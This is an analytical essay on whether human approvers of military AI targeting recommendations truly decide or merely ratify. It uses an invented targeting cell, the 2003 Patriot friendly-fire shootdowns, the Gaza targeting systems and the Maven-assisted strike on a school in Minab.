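# Telling a commander's decision from the ratification of options framed by a machine

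## What is the difference between deciding and ratifying?

Armed forces use software to make assessments, find targets, draft plans and rank the options that reach a commander. Often a person keeps the formal authority and must consent before anyone acts, and the software is then usually called a decision support system. That person may weigh the case and reach a view, or may simply approve what the software proposed. It is hard to tell from outside which of the two happened, but the difference matters because the law of war places its duties on people, and because a check that nobody really performs gives civilians no protection.

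### An invented targeting cell

In a hypothetical targeting cell, four approvers (the officers whose consent the procedure requires) work a 12-hour shift. Software sends them 480 nominations, each a proposal to strike one vehicle or building, and each nomination goes to one approver. In 24 of them the software has mislabeled the object, but nobody in the cell knows which ones or how many. Each approver has 120 nominations to review and, without breaks, six minutes for each. Every approval carries a name, a time and a signature.

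One of the four officers opens the imagery, compares it with the day before, looks for civilians, and would have refused if the supposed missile launcher had turned out to be a water tanker. Another signs each nomination as it comes up and would have signed for the tanker too. If the nominations are all good, the two officers leave the same log entries. An investigator with only the log can establish who signed and when, but not what either officer would have done with a worse case, which is where they differ.

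These numbers are plausible. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes Avengers, a Ukrainian platform that can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week from drone and camera feeds, while humans validate the targets and allocate munitions. Spread evenly over the week, that is up to about 857 per 12-hour shift. The comparison is rough, since an identified asset is not yet a nomination and Ukraine may well have more than four people validating. Ukrainian officials present Avengers as a filter for human judgment, not a replacement for it, but *Human vs Machine* asks at what volume humans are no longer really validating the targets.

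Members of the US Congress heard much the same doubt on 16 September 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The hearing notice listed the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions among the growing concerns. Anna Mysyshyn, who directs the Institute for Innovative Governance, testified that an approval button does not demonstrate human control, because the person pressing it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge what is on the screen (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Her point holds whatever the facts of any particular strike, since a button records consent but not how the person arrived at it. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) has since set out what legislators should ask Defense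 Department officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm.

### From data to signature

The approver joins at the sixth of the seven steps between a sensor and a strike. The table shows these steps for the invented cell, with invented figures for the earlier steps.

| Step | What happens | What drops out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data collection | Drones, cameras and intercepts cover part of the area | Anything no sensor covers, including signs of civilian use |
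| Machine assessment | Software scores 6,000 objects and gives each its likeliest label | The second-likeliest label |
| Filtering | A score threshold and a set of rules leave 900 objects | 5,100 objects |
| Ranking | Software orders the 900 by military value and forwards the top 480 | 420 objects |
| Presentation | The screen shows one label, one location and one proposed weapon | Other ways to treat the same object, such as watching it for another hour |
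| Consent | An approver signs or refuses | Whatever the approver refuses |
| Action | A unit carries out the strike | Nothing further, unless someone aborts |

Before an approver sees anything, software has removed 5,520 objects and most of the alternatives for the remaining 480. The approver is left with machine-framed options, which are choices that software has generated, filtered or ranked before a human sees them. An approver can still decide about such an option, but the framing limits what the decision is about. An officer may judge each of 120 nominations with great care and still have no say in which 120 came up.

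Systems differ in how much of this process the software performs. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) separates descriptive uses, which collect and organise data, from predictive uses, which estimate what will happen, and prescriptive uses, which recommend a course of action. The distinction affects how many chances people have to catch a mistake. Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales said at a 2023 panel in The Hague that when software only detects objects in satellite images, people later in the process can catch its errors, but that much less of this human buffer remains when software selects the action (Woodcock, *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*, 2023).

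Screen design can restore some options. Jurriaan van Diggelen, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, told the same panel that a system can show only the action with the highest probability, or several actions with the advantages and drawbacks of each. He thought users were more critical when they saw several. Extra layers of approval are a less certain remedy. The Maven Smart System, which helps US forces identify and strike targets, sends those targets through chain-of-command approval, according to cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*. A second signature adds a check only if the second officer examines the case afresh. If that officer sees the same screen and relies on the first signature, both officers may have approved the strike without deciding on it.

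### What the words mean

A substantive decision is an approval whose outcome depended on the approver's own assessment of the case. A ratification is an approval that the approver would have given regardless of the recommendation's merits. Both definitions depend on what the approver would have done had the case been different, so agreement with the machine is not a sign of ratification. A careful officer will usually agree with software that is usually right. A single approval can also combine the two, as when an officer decides that the street is clear of civilians but ratifies the claim that the vehicle is a launcher.

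Public debate usually uses a different pair of terms, "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". A human in the loop must consent before anything happens, while an action with a human on the loop proceeds unless that person stops it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds these terms in use among technology companies, scholars and the White House, which uses them in nuclear policy. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, restate the distinction in causal terms. The human in the loop is a gate, because the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. The human on the loop is a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can prevent or change the result. A mandatory sign-off is therefore a gate, however routine it has become, and a short window for a veto is a switch.

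On this account, an officer can be "in the loop" without deciding anything. The strike does not happen without the officer's signature, but the officer might also have signed a worse nomination, in which case their judgment contributed nothing. Baum and Laux conclude that a person who must click "approve" every time without exercising judgment is in the loop but oversees nothing, and that someone on the loop who is able and prepared to step in may do better. Bode, writing about the military, similarly argues that a human at the end of the process provides only nominal control, and that focusing on that human draws attention away from earlier stages such as data preparation.

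The officer who signs without looking has formal authority, the recognised right to approve, change or reject an action. But much of the effective authority, the actual influence over what is done (economists call it real authority), lies with whoever chose the score threshold and the ranking rule. One cause of this split is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence against it. Bode notes that this tendency grows under pressure and stress, which are ordinary conditions in war. An approver who has no time to look, or has orders never to hold up the queue, will ratify even without automation bias.

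The phrase "own assessment" is problematic. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law on the panel that Woodcock reported, objected that people who talk of control imagine a human who judges the situation independently, when in practice nobody can separate the machine's influence from the person's. Baum and Laux sort the cases by asking whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgment by independent means, and they treat the answer as a matter of degree. Telling decisions from ratifications seems to require less than full independence. It seems enough that some fact about the case could have changed the approver's answer while the software's output stayed the same. An officer who can see the tanker in the raw video meets that standard, but one whose screen shows only a label and a score does not, however hard he or she thinks, unless another source of information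 is available.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Meaningful human control is the demand that humans influence the use of force in substance, and not only in form. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. British ministers had promised that weapons would always operate under human control, yet a 2011 doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensor data. *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36, replied that a promise of human control was not enough, since some human always sets some parameters of a mission. The organisation asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks. This included information for the operator on why any specific object had been identified as a target, a positive human action to start the attack,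 and accountability for its outcome.

Three years later, Article 36 (2016) stated that a human who presses a "fire" button in response to indications from a computer, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. This premise bears most directly on the invented cell. The organisation conceded that "meaningful" was a placeholder, but answered that "appropriate" or "effective" would leave the same question open. The US directive on autonomous weapons, which refers to appropriate levels of human judgment, arguably leaves it open too.

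Diplomats quickly took up the phrase "meaningful human control". It became a major theme when delegations from 87 countries met in May 2014 under the UN convention on conventional weapons, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Law and Meaningful Human Control*. The phrase became less precise as people began to drop the words "over individual attacks". As *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out, the control might then be over a weapon, over some of its functions or over each attack. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) widens the scope further, extending the demand to all military AI systems, with attention to speed, scale and the limits of human cognition. A commander could therefore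 have meaningful control over a system, in the sense of choosing when to switch it on, and still ratify every strike it proposes.

### The candidate tests

Six tests might distinguish the two officers in the cell. Four of them use evidence about the conditions of approval. The time test is whether the approver had long enough to assess the case. The alternatives test is whether the approver could have found or produced an option other than the one on the screen. The understanding test is whether the approver knew enough about the basis of the recommendation to doubt it. The refusal test is whether the approver could in practice have said no or asked for a delay.

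The other two use evidence about behaviour. The override rate is the share of machine recommendations that approvers reject or change. A planted error is a wrong recommendation that an examiner inserts to see whether approvers catch it.

Civilian regulation has a similar split. In *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect tests of human oversight under the EU's AI Act to range from checklists to experiments. The checklists, which resemble the tests of conditions, turn the legal text into items for an auditor. The experiments measure whether oversight works in a given setting, so they resemble the tests of behaviour, and they require substantial expertise in empirical methods. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues (2026) include the means to evaluate effectiveness among the requirements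 for effective oversight.

The tests can disagree because the conditions establish only that an officer had the opportunity to decide, while behaviour shows whether officers use it. If the approver who signs everything has six quiet minutes, a clear explanation and a working "reject" button, every condition is met, but he still lets the planted errors through. The careful approver with only twenty seconds fails the time condition, yet he catches the error because he happens to know that the building is a clinic. Override rates alone can also mislead. A cell that rejected 24 nominations at random would have the same 5 percent override rate as one that found all 24 wrong nominations, but on average it would stop only 1.2 of them.

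Behavioural evidence is also limited because it describes an officer or a cell over many cases. It may show that someone catches four in five planted errors, but not whether that person was paying attention during a particular strike. Evidence about conditions can relate to a single strike, but it shows only what was possible.

### Deciding, being right and being responsible

Whether an approver decided is a separate question from whether the approval was correct. If all four approvers signed every nomination unread, the cell would still be right 456 times out of 480, or 95 percent of the time. The careful officer might study one of the 24 wrong nominations for six minutes and approve it because the tanker looked like a launcher from above. That officer would have made a substantive decision, but a mistaken one. A commander who judges approvers only by results will therefore learn mostly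 how good the software is.

Responsibility is a further question. An officer who fails to decide can still be blamed, and if there was time to look and freedom to refuse, the blame may be for that failure itself. If the cell worked too fast to allow either, more of the blame belongs to those who set the pace. Philosophers sometimes combine the questions by requiring both that behaviour respond to the relevant human reasons (the tracking condition) and that an informed, responsible human be identifiable behind it (the tracing condition), but an investigator still has to establish each from different evidence. Article 36 expected inquiries to begin with the human judgment at the moment of activation and allowed that the fault might lie elsewhere, in a malfunction or in bad information about the context. It wanted accountability to cover the people who produce and maintain the technology as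 well as the commander. In the invented cell, that would include whoever set the score threshold, a choice that affected all 480 nominations and appears nowhere in the approval log.

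## What did Patriot crews decide in the 2003 friendly-fire shootdowns?

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft in the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It hit a British Tornado on the night of 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three aircrew in total. British and American investigators examined what the operators saw and did between the software mislabelling each aircraft and the launch, so the public record contains much more than an approval log would. It suggests that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado came close to just ratifying the software's label. In the F/A-18 case, the officer whose order released the missiles may not have meant to approve a shot at all.

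### The two operating modes

A Patriot battery's radar detects an object, and its software classifies it as, for example, an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Two soldiers watch the results from a control station on a truck, while a battalion command post coordinates several batteries. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Baum and Laux call the first arrangement a gate and the second a switch. In both modes, an operator can still abort the missile in flight.

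Much of what is public about these modes comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley recalls warning the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so his account of 2003 also supports the advice he had already given. He traces the mode to Safeguard, a short-lived 1970s system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where the software can more easily mistake one object for another. Automatic mode also gives operators few chances to influence an engagement once it has begun.

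When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. Practice changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot crews faced Iraqi Scud missiles. Engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a human to take part in each step. Hawley thinks the apparent success against the Scuds led the Army to trust automatic mode more than it should have.

### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radar, coming straight at the battery. The aircraft's flight profile had met the software's criteria for such a missile. The crew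 sent an identification signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, and the crew launched.

Two identification checks had failed. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery could check for Mode 4, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with broken identification equipment.

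According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be counted from different moments, such as the first appearance of the symbol and the end of the identification check, but neither source explains its count. The board's figure probably deserves more weight, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

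The crew checked for an answer from the Tornado before firing, and would presumably have held fire if it had answered. But the lack of an answer was already one of the software's criteria, so the check repeated part of the machine's assessment. The crew seems to have had no other information that could have distinguished a Tornado from a missile while the symbol stayed the same. Their approval was therefore close to a ratification, even though nobody was careless. They could still choose when to fire, but waiting would have risked their lives if the missile was real, and they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

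The people who set the classification criteria had more influence over the outcome. Their criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the board thought the criteria should have fitted the known Iraqi threat much more closely. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing procedures and rules. It found no negligence, and nobody was disciplined, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is compatible with the British findings, which listed the rules themselves among eight groups of contributory factors.

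### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, which would otherwise run by itself, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley believes that commanders wanted a "second look" before any engagement.

On 2 April Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery reported an incoming Iraqi missile. The battalion command post also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later the crew of another battery, closer to the front, detected a missile and concluded that their battery was among the targets. Each report made the operators more confident in the others, according to the Central Command summary described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

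The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at the command post, then ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order amounted to an order to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

There was no ballistic missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars, and *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close to one another could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the predicted position, searched for a missile and found White's aircraft. If this explanation is right, the agreement that reassured the operators was weak evidence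 of a missile, because having several radars nearby helped cause the error.

*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a report for the Dallas television station CBS 11, gives more detail but relies on unnamed sources for its account of the shootdown. The display showed the supposed missile launching from Iraq and hitting the position of Echo Battery, which fired. Operators could have opened a panel of flight data to see whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, which made the events very hard to reconstruct.

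The accounts disagree on the most important point, which is what the command post ordered. Central Command says the post ordered the launch of two missiles, while Hawley and the sources Riggs cites describe an order to ready the launchers. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that the inquiry found violations of standard launch procedures, but the published summary gave no details. Hawley's version seems more likely because his team read documents from the boards of inquiry and Riggs's sources describe the same order.

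If Central Command is right, several people approved a shot in the mistaken belief that they had confirmed the target, but if Hawley is right, nobody approved it. The launch required the director's order, so a log would show a human in the loop, even though the director was not deciding whether to fire. In that case, the order was neither a substantive decision nor a ratification. The standby arrangement failed as a safeguard because the same command both prepared for an engagement and permitted it.

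Another crew did make a decision that night, if Riggs's sources are accurate. About 100 miles south of Echo Battery, Alpha Battery's display relabeled the other F/A-18 in White's flight from unknown to ballistic missile. Alpha had orders to launch, but its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. They were farther from the front and had more time. The next day, Echo's display showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with the command post. Echo had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and held fire. In both cases, the display showed the same kind of label that had led to White's death, and the officers' own assessment changed the outcome.

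### Two engagements out of eleven

The Army Research Laboratory counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, which makes 18 percent friendly fire. *Machine Failing* puts the figure at 25 percent, or three of twelve, because it includes an incident in which a US F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the jet. That was also friendly fire, but the battery did not shoot.

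The 18 percent figure is the share of engagements that hit the wrong target. It doesn't measure the software's error rate because it leaves out every wrong label that did not lead to a launch, and Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. It also doesn't measure how well crews caught errors, since many of the false tracks may have vanished on their own or appeared while launchers were on standby. The figure also excludes six Iraqi missiles that Patriot units did not fire at because of where the missiles were going to land, according to a Central Command spokesperson in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

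The labels were dangerous partly because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, compared the nine missile engagements with some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile labels would be wrong. The board made the same general point that with up to 60 Patriot units watching so many flights, even very unlikely failures could lead to friendly fire.

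The board concluded that Patriot's operating protocol was a poor match for this war. It was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack. The board also found that Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air defence systems shared too little information. It recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training.

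### Whether an untrained crew controls anything

Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The laboratory looked at how Patriot had been tested and its crews trained before the shootdowns. Hawley reported in 2007 that operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified targets, but the information had not reached operator training. Crews practised routines instead of judgment. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon to entrust to crews with such limited training.

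The laboratory said that soldiers had effective control only if they made the final decisions, and that uncritically accepting the machine's recommendation did not count as effective control. Hawley went further, concluding from this that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever mode it is in. US policy requires "positive human control" over such weapons, but he says nobody has ever clearly defined the term. In his experience, developers and commanders considered the requirement met even when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console.

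His claim fits the Tornado fairly well, because the crew had little basis for disagreeing with the symbol. It fits the F/A-18 only in part. Better training might have taught the tactical director what the order would do, but a clearer control could have prevented the mistake without any training. *Machine Failing* is sceptical of the emphasis on crews and argues that even more experienced operators could probably not have reduced the risk by much, since they had so little time and information. Alpha Battery is some evidence against that, though it had more time than Echo. Hawley himself has become less sure that training is enough. He now questions what "adequately trained" means for people who must supervise a nearly autonomous system, and says that expecting them to do so reliably is unreasonable in many respects.

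The main argument on the other side is Patriot's record against real missiles. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life. This record is consistent with Hawley's claim about who was in control, because a crew that always followed the software would also have engaged all nine, but a slower procedure could put such results at risk. Hawley accepts that a saturation attack, in which many missiles arrive at once, calls for a high level of automation, and that operators who trust the system too little can also cause a failure. A highly automated mode may be the only workable one under such an attack, even though it is reckless when thousands of friendly flights are in the air.

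### The proposed reprimand and the reforms

An Army board of inquiry recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the engagement after launch, when the board believed there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley called this hindsight bias and thought the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army had trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged. His objection resembles the later idea of a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The reprimand was apparently never issued. A Central Command spokeswoman told The Washington Post in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

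The first reform, made after the second shootdown, only moved the decision to fire from Patriot crews to the Air Force controller. The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence and required its controller to authorise each shot. Hawley thought this took Patriot out of the fight, because there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so the rule was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

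Engineers later replaced the standby arrangement with a control named Weapon Safe, described in Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). When Weapon Safe is on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. This addresses the ambiguity in the F/A-18 case, because the operator now knows that the action means consent. But it cannot ensure that the operator has grounds for consenting, and it would have changed little in the Tornado case.

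The Army also added oversight to the chain of command for engagements. It put situations like those of 2003 into training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. Most important, in Hawley's view, it accepted that the system is not always right. But it did not substantially lengthen training, and its personnel practices kept moving operators on before they became proficient. A demonstration of training built around difficult cases went well, yet the Army bought more equipment and largely kept its method of instruction. According to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), a Navy investigation into how the USS Gettysburg shot down another F/A-18 also found rushed training, along with failed equipment.

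In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, an early check on the reforms, Hawley found that friendly fire and the conditions that lead to it were still too frequent. Eleven years later, he reported that such incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not go as planned and operators faced something they had not trained for.

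## How much time does a real decision need?

The time test has to compare the time an approver had with the time the case required. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, which alone does not show whether they could have decided. A minute is plenty of time for an officer to refuse to strike a building they know is a hospital, but far too little to find out who lives in an unfamiliar house.

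A real decision needs enough time for the approver to read the case, check it against other evidence, weigh the result and, if the answer is no, get the refusal to someone who can still stop the action. The available time runs from when the approver sees the case to the last moment a refusal would make a difference. If that is too short for all four steps, the approver has to skip something and, at least on whatever was skipped, is ratifying rather than deciding.

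The check only helps if the other evidence has a different origin from the recommendation, which is why the Tornado crew's identification signal added so little. Weighing can take a while even when the facts are clear. Under British targeting doctrine, according to an essay in the defence magazine War on the Rocks, a legal adviser says whether forces could lawfully strike and a policy adviser says whether they should. In the essay's hypothetical case, a strike on an enemy commander would be lawful but would almost certainly end secret ceasefire talks, and studying the imagery further would not settle whether to strike.

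Commanders also need time to refuse an option. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN report that US forces were preparing to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for nuclear weapons. According to CNN's sources, military planes were already in the air when the error was discovered. There was still time to call off the boarding, but a missile strike might have been over by then.

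### The workload of the invented cell

The four approvers in the invented cell have six minutes per nomination. Suppose a proper review takes 15: two minutes to read the case, eight to compare it with other imagery and records, four to weigh the case and one to send a refusal. An officer who keeps to six minutes runs out of time halfway through the comparison and never gets to weigh the case.

Over 12 hours the four officers have 2,880 working minutes between them, enough for 192 proper reviews. The other 288 of the 480 nominations don't get one. If the 24 wrong nominations are spread evenly, about 10 are among the 192 and about 14 among the 288. If we also assume, generously, that a proper review catches every error and never rejects a valid target, the result depends on what the cell does with the 288.

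| Treatment of the other 288 | Wrong strikes | Valid targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve them | About 14 | The cell approves all 456 |
| Delay them | None, if each gets a proper review later | The cell approves about 182 in this shift and the rest wait |
| Reject them | None | The cell approves about 182 and gives up about 274 |

If the cell approves the 288 nominations it has not reviewed, it ratifies 60 percent of the total. If it delays them, the officers need another 18 hours to clear the backlog, even with no new nominations. If the software sends 480 more every shift, the backlog grows by 288 per shift and passes 4,000 within a week of round-the-clock work. Many of the vehicles will have moved before the officers get to them, so the officers would need fresh information. Rejecting all 288 prevents the wrong strikes, but like blanket approval, it involves no judgment on each case,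 and it may leave a real missile launcher free to fire.

The cell could also give each of the 480 nominations six minutes. Full reviews of 192 nominations catch 40 percent of the errors, so hurried reviews of all 480 would prevent more wrong strikes if they caught more than that. The cell might then protect civilians better even though no officer had fully assessed any case. To review every nomination fully, the cell would need ten approvers instead of four, or a higher score threshold that sent it only 192 nominations, and the approvers can't make either change themselves.

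### Inherent and induced scarcity

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why approvers run short of time. Scarcity is inherent when the situation sets the deadline. The paper's example is nuclear early warning, since a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. Scarcity is induced when superiors press people to keep up with the machine. In the invented cell, scarcity is largely induced because someone chose the number of officers and the length of the queue, although a moving vehicle can also set a deadline.

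AI is attractive for nuclear warning because faster detection should give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues doubt it will, because someone has to verify the software's warning, which may use up the time saved. They give three reasons why verification would be slow. No one can tell from a high accuracy rate in tests whether a particular alarm is one of the rare false ones. Image-recognition software and similar systems can make mistakes that a human observer would never make, so experience with human error is a poor guide. And officers may need to understand why the software raised the alarm, which is hard when its workings are opaque.

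Suppose software detects a launch four minutes sooner than people would, but officers need six minutes longer to confirm its warning than they would a person's. They then have two minutes less to decide. Skipping the confirmation would be reckless, since real nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector's alarms would mostly be false. But Amoroso and colleagues give no measured times, and they claim only that verification may cancel the gain. Officers might also confirm a warning with other sensors while the software is still processing, which would preserve some of the time saved.

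The distinction between inherent and induced scarcity matters most when choosing a remedy. An order from above can relieve induced scarcity by slowing the queue or adding staff, but it cannot give a commander more time against an incoming missile. Commanders may dispute which kind they face, because an enemy that strikes faster also sets a deadline. Amoroso and colleagues treat the fear of falling behind as a driver of the race towards faster decisions. That fear is a real military consideration, but it does not apply equally to every target, since some, such as fuel depots, will usually still be there the next day.

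### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Amoroso and colleagues take their example of induced scarcity from two investigations that the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published in 2023 and 2024. The investigations described three systems that the Israeli military used after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings to bomb, Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and Where's Daddy tracked those people to their homes. A team in the military's targeting division reviewed the machine-generated lists and approved or rejected each entry.

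The number of targets produced reportedly rose from 50 a year to 100 a day. One anonymous source compared the work to a factory and said there was no time to look into a target in depth. Superiors, the source said, judged staff by how many targets they generated. Another source, describing Lavender, said the human reviewer was often just a "rubber stamp". This source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person Lavender had marked was male.

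The magazines also reported that the systems made what the military regarded as errors in about 10 percent of cases. Some of the people wrongly marked had only a loose connection to a militant group, and some had none.

If the 20-second account is accurate, the reviewer did decide something, because a woman on the screen would have changed the answer. But the reviewer ratified the most important claim, that the man was a militant, because the check could not detect when Lavender had got this wrong. If the error rate is also accurate, a reviewer who approved every man on such a list without any other check would have been right about nine times in ten, which may help explain why a habit like this can last.

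The Israeli military rejected the Lavender account in April 2024. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict who was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. A directive does not show how long analysts took. But if other analysts had examined the target earlier, the 20 seconds might have been the last step of a longer review.

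Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute, because the sources are anonymous and Amoroso and colleagues cite only the magazines for these claims. The complaints about output come from the 2023 investigation and the 20-second figure comes from the 2024 one, so they may describe different staff or different systems. Amoroso and colleagues nevertheless treat the error rate as known and conclude that the practice violated the duty to take precautions in attack, which is probably too confident. The evidence does support the claim that some people inside the process felt their superiors had set a pace too fast for them to examine the cases.

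### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System had a central part in the war the United States began with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and sits between the first intelligence reports and the later stages of review, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Palantir, which makes Maven, says humans select and approve the targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told senators that "humans make decisions" in the war as a whole, Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*.

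US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Retired General Michael Kurilla, who ran US Central Command before the war, said the command had built a system that could strike over 1,000 targets a day, with capacity for more, and that his successor was using it against Iran.

The essay in War on the Rocks divides 24 hours by 1,000 targets to get roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how long each review took, because planners were choosing first-day targets before the war started and did not have to review them one at a time. Ten officers sharing 1,000 targets over 24 hours would have had more than 14 minutes for each. An investigator would need to know how many people approved targets and how many hours they spent to apply the time test properly, and neither figure is public.

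Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told reporters that staff in past conflicts had spent hours drawing up lists of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. The work included assessing how each target served the aims of the operation, so at least some of what the software sped up was judgment. The time saved apparently did not lead to longer reviews, because the order for an overwhelming first assault also shortened the time for finalising targets.

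Two US Tomahawk missiles destroyed one of the first-day targets, the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern town of Minab. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 teachers. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children.

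The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the US targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show a fence and a separate entrance by 2016, and brightly painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. An American analyst recorded changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database. Staff then entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

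Press accounts differ on what warnings people had. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, although it is unclear why they expected this. CNN's sources said in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that old records needed rechecking, and that senior commanders set them aside to move quickly. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, adds from the same report that analysts had updated the data on mobile and higher-threat sites first, which left fixed sites like this one largely unverified.

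Both accounts could be true of different people. In the first, staff relied on software to check the targets, and the software was not doing so. In the second, commanders knew that a check had not been done and approved targets anyway. They would then have made a real decision to accept the risk of old data across many targets, but not a decision about the school itself. Neither account identifies who approved the strike on the school or what that person saw, so nobody outside the investigation can say whether the approval was a ratification.

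The shortage of time seems to have been mostly self-imposed. The school had stood there for years, and Washington chose when to start the war. Planners had a military reason for speed, since they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond. That was a reason to strike many targets at once, but not to skip checks in the weeks before.

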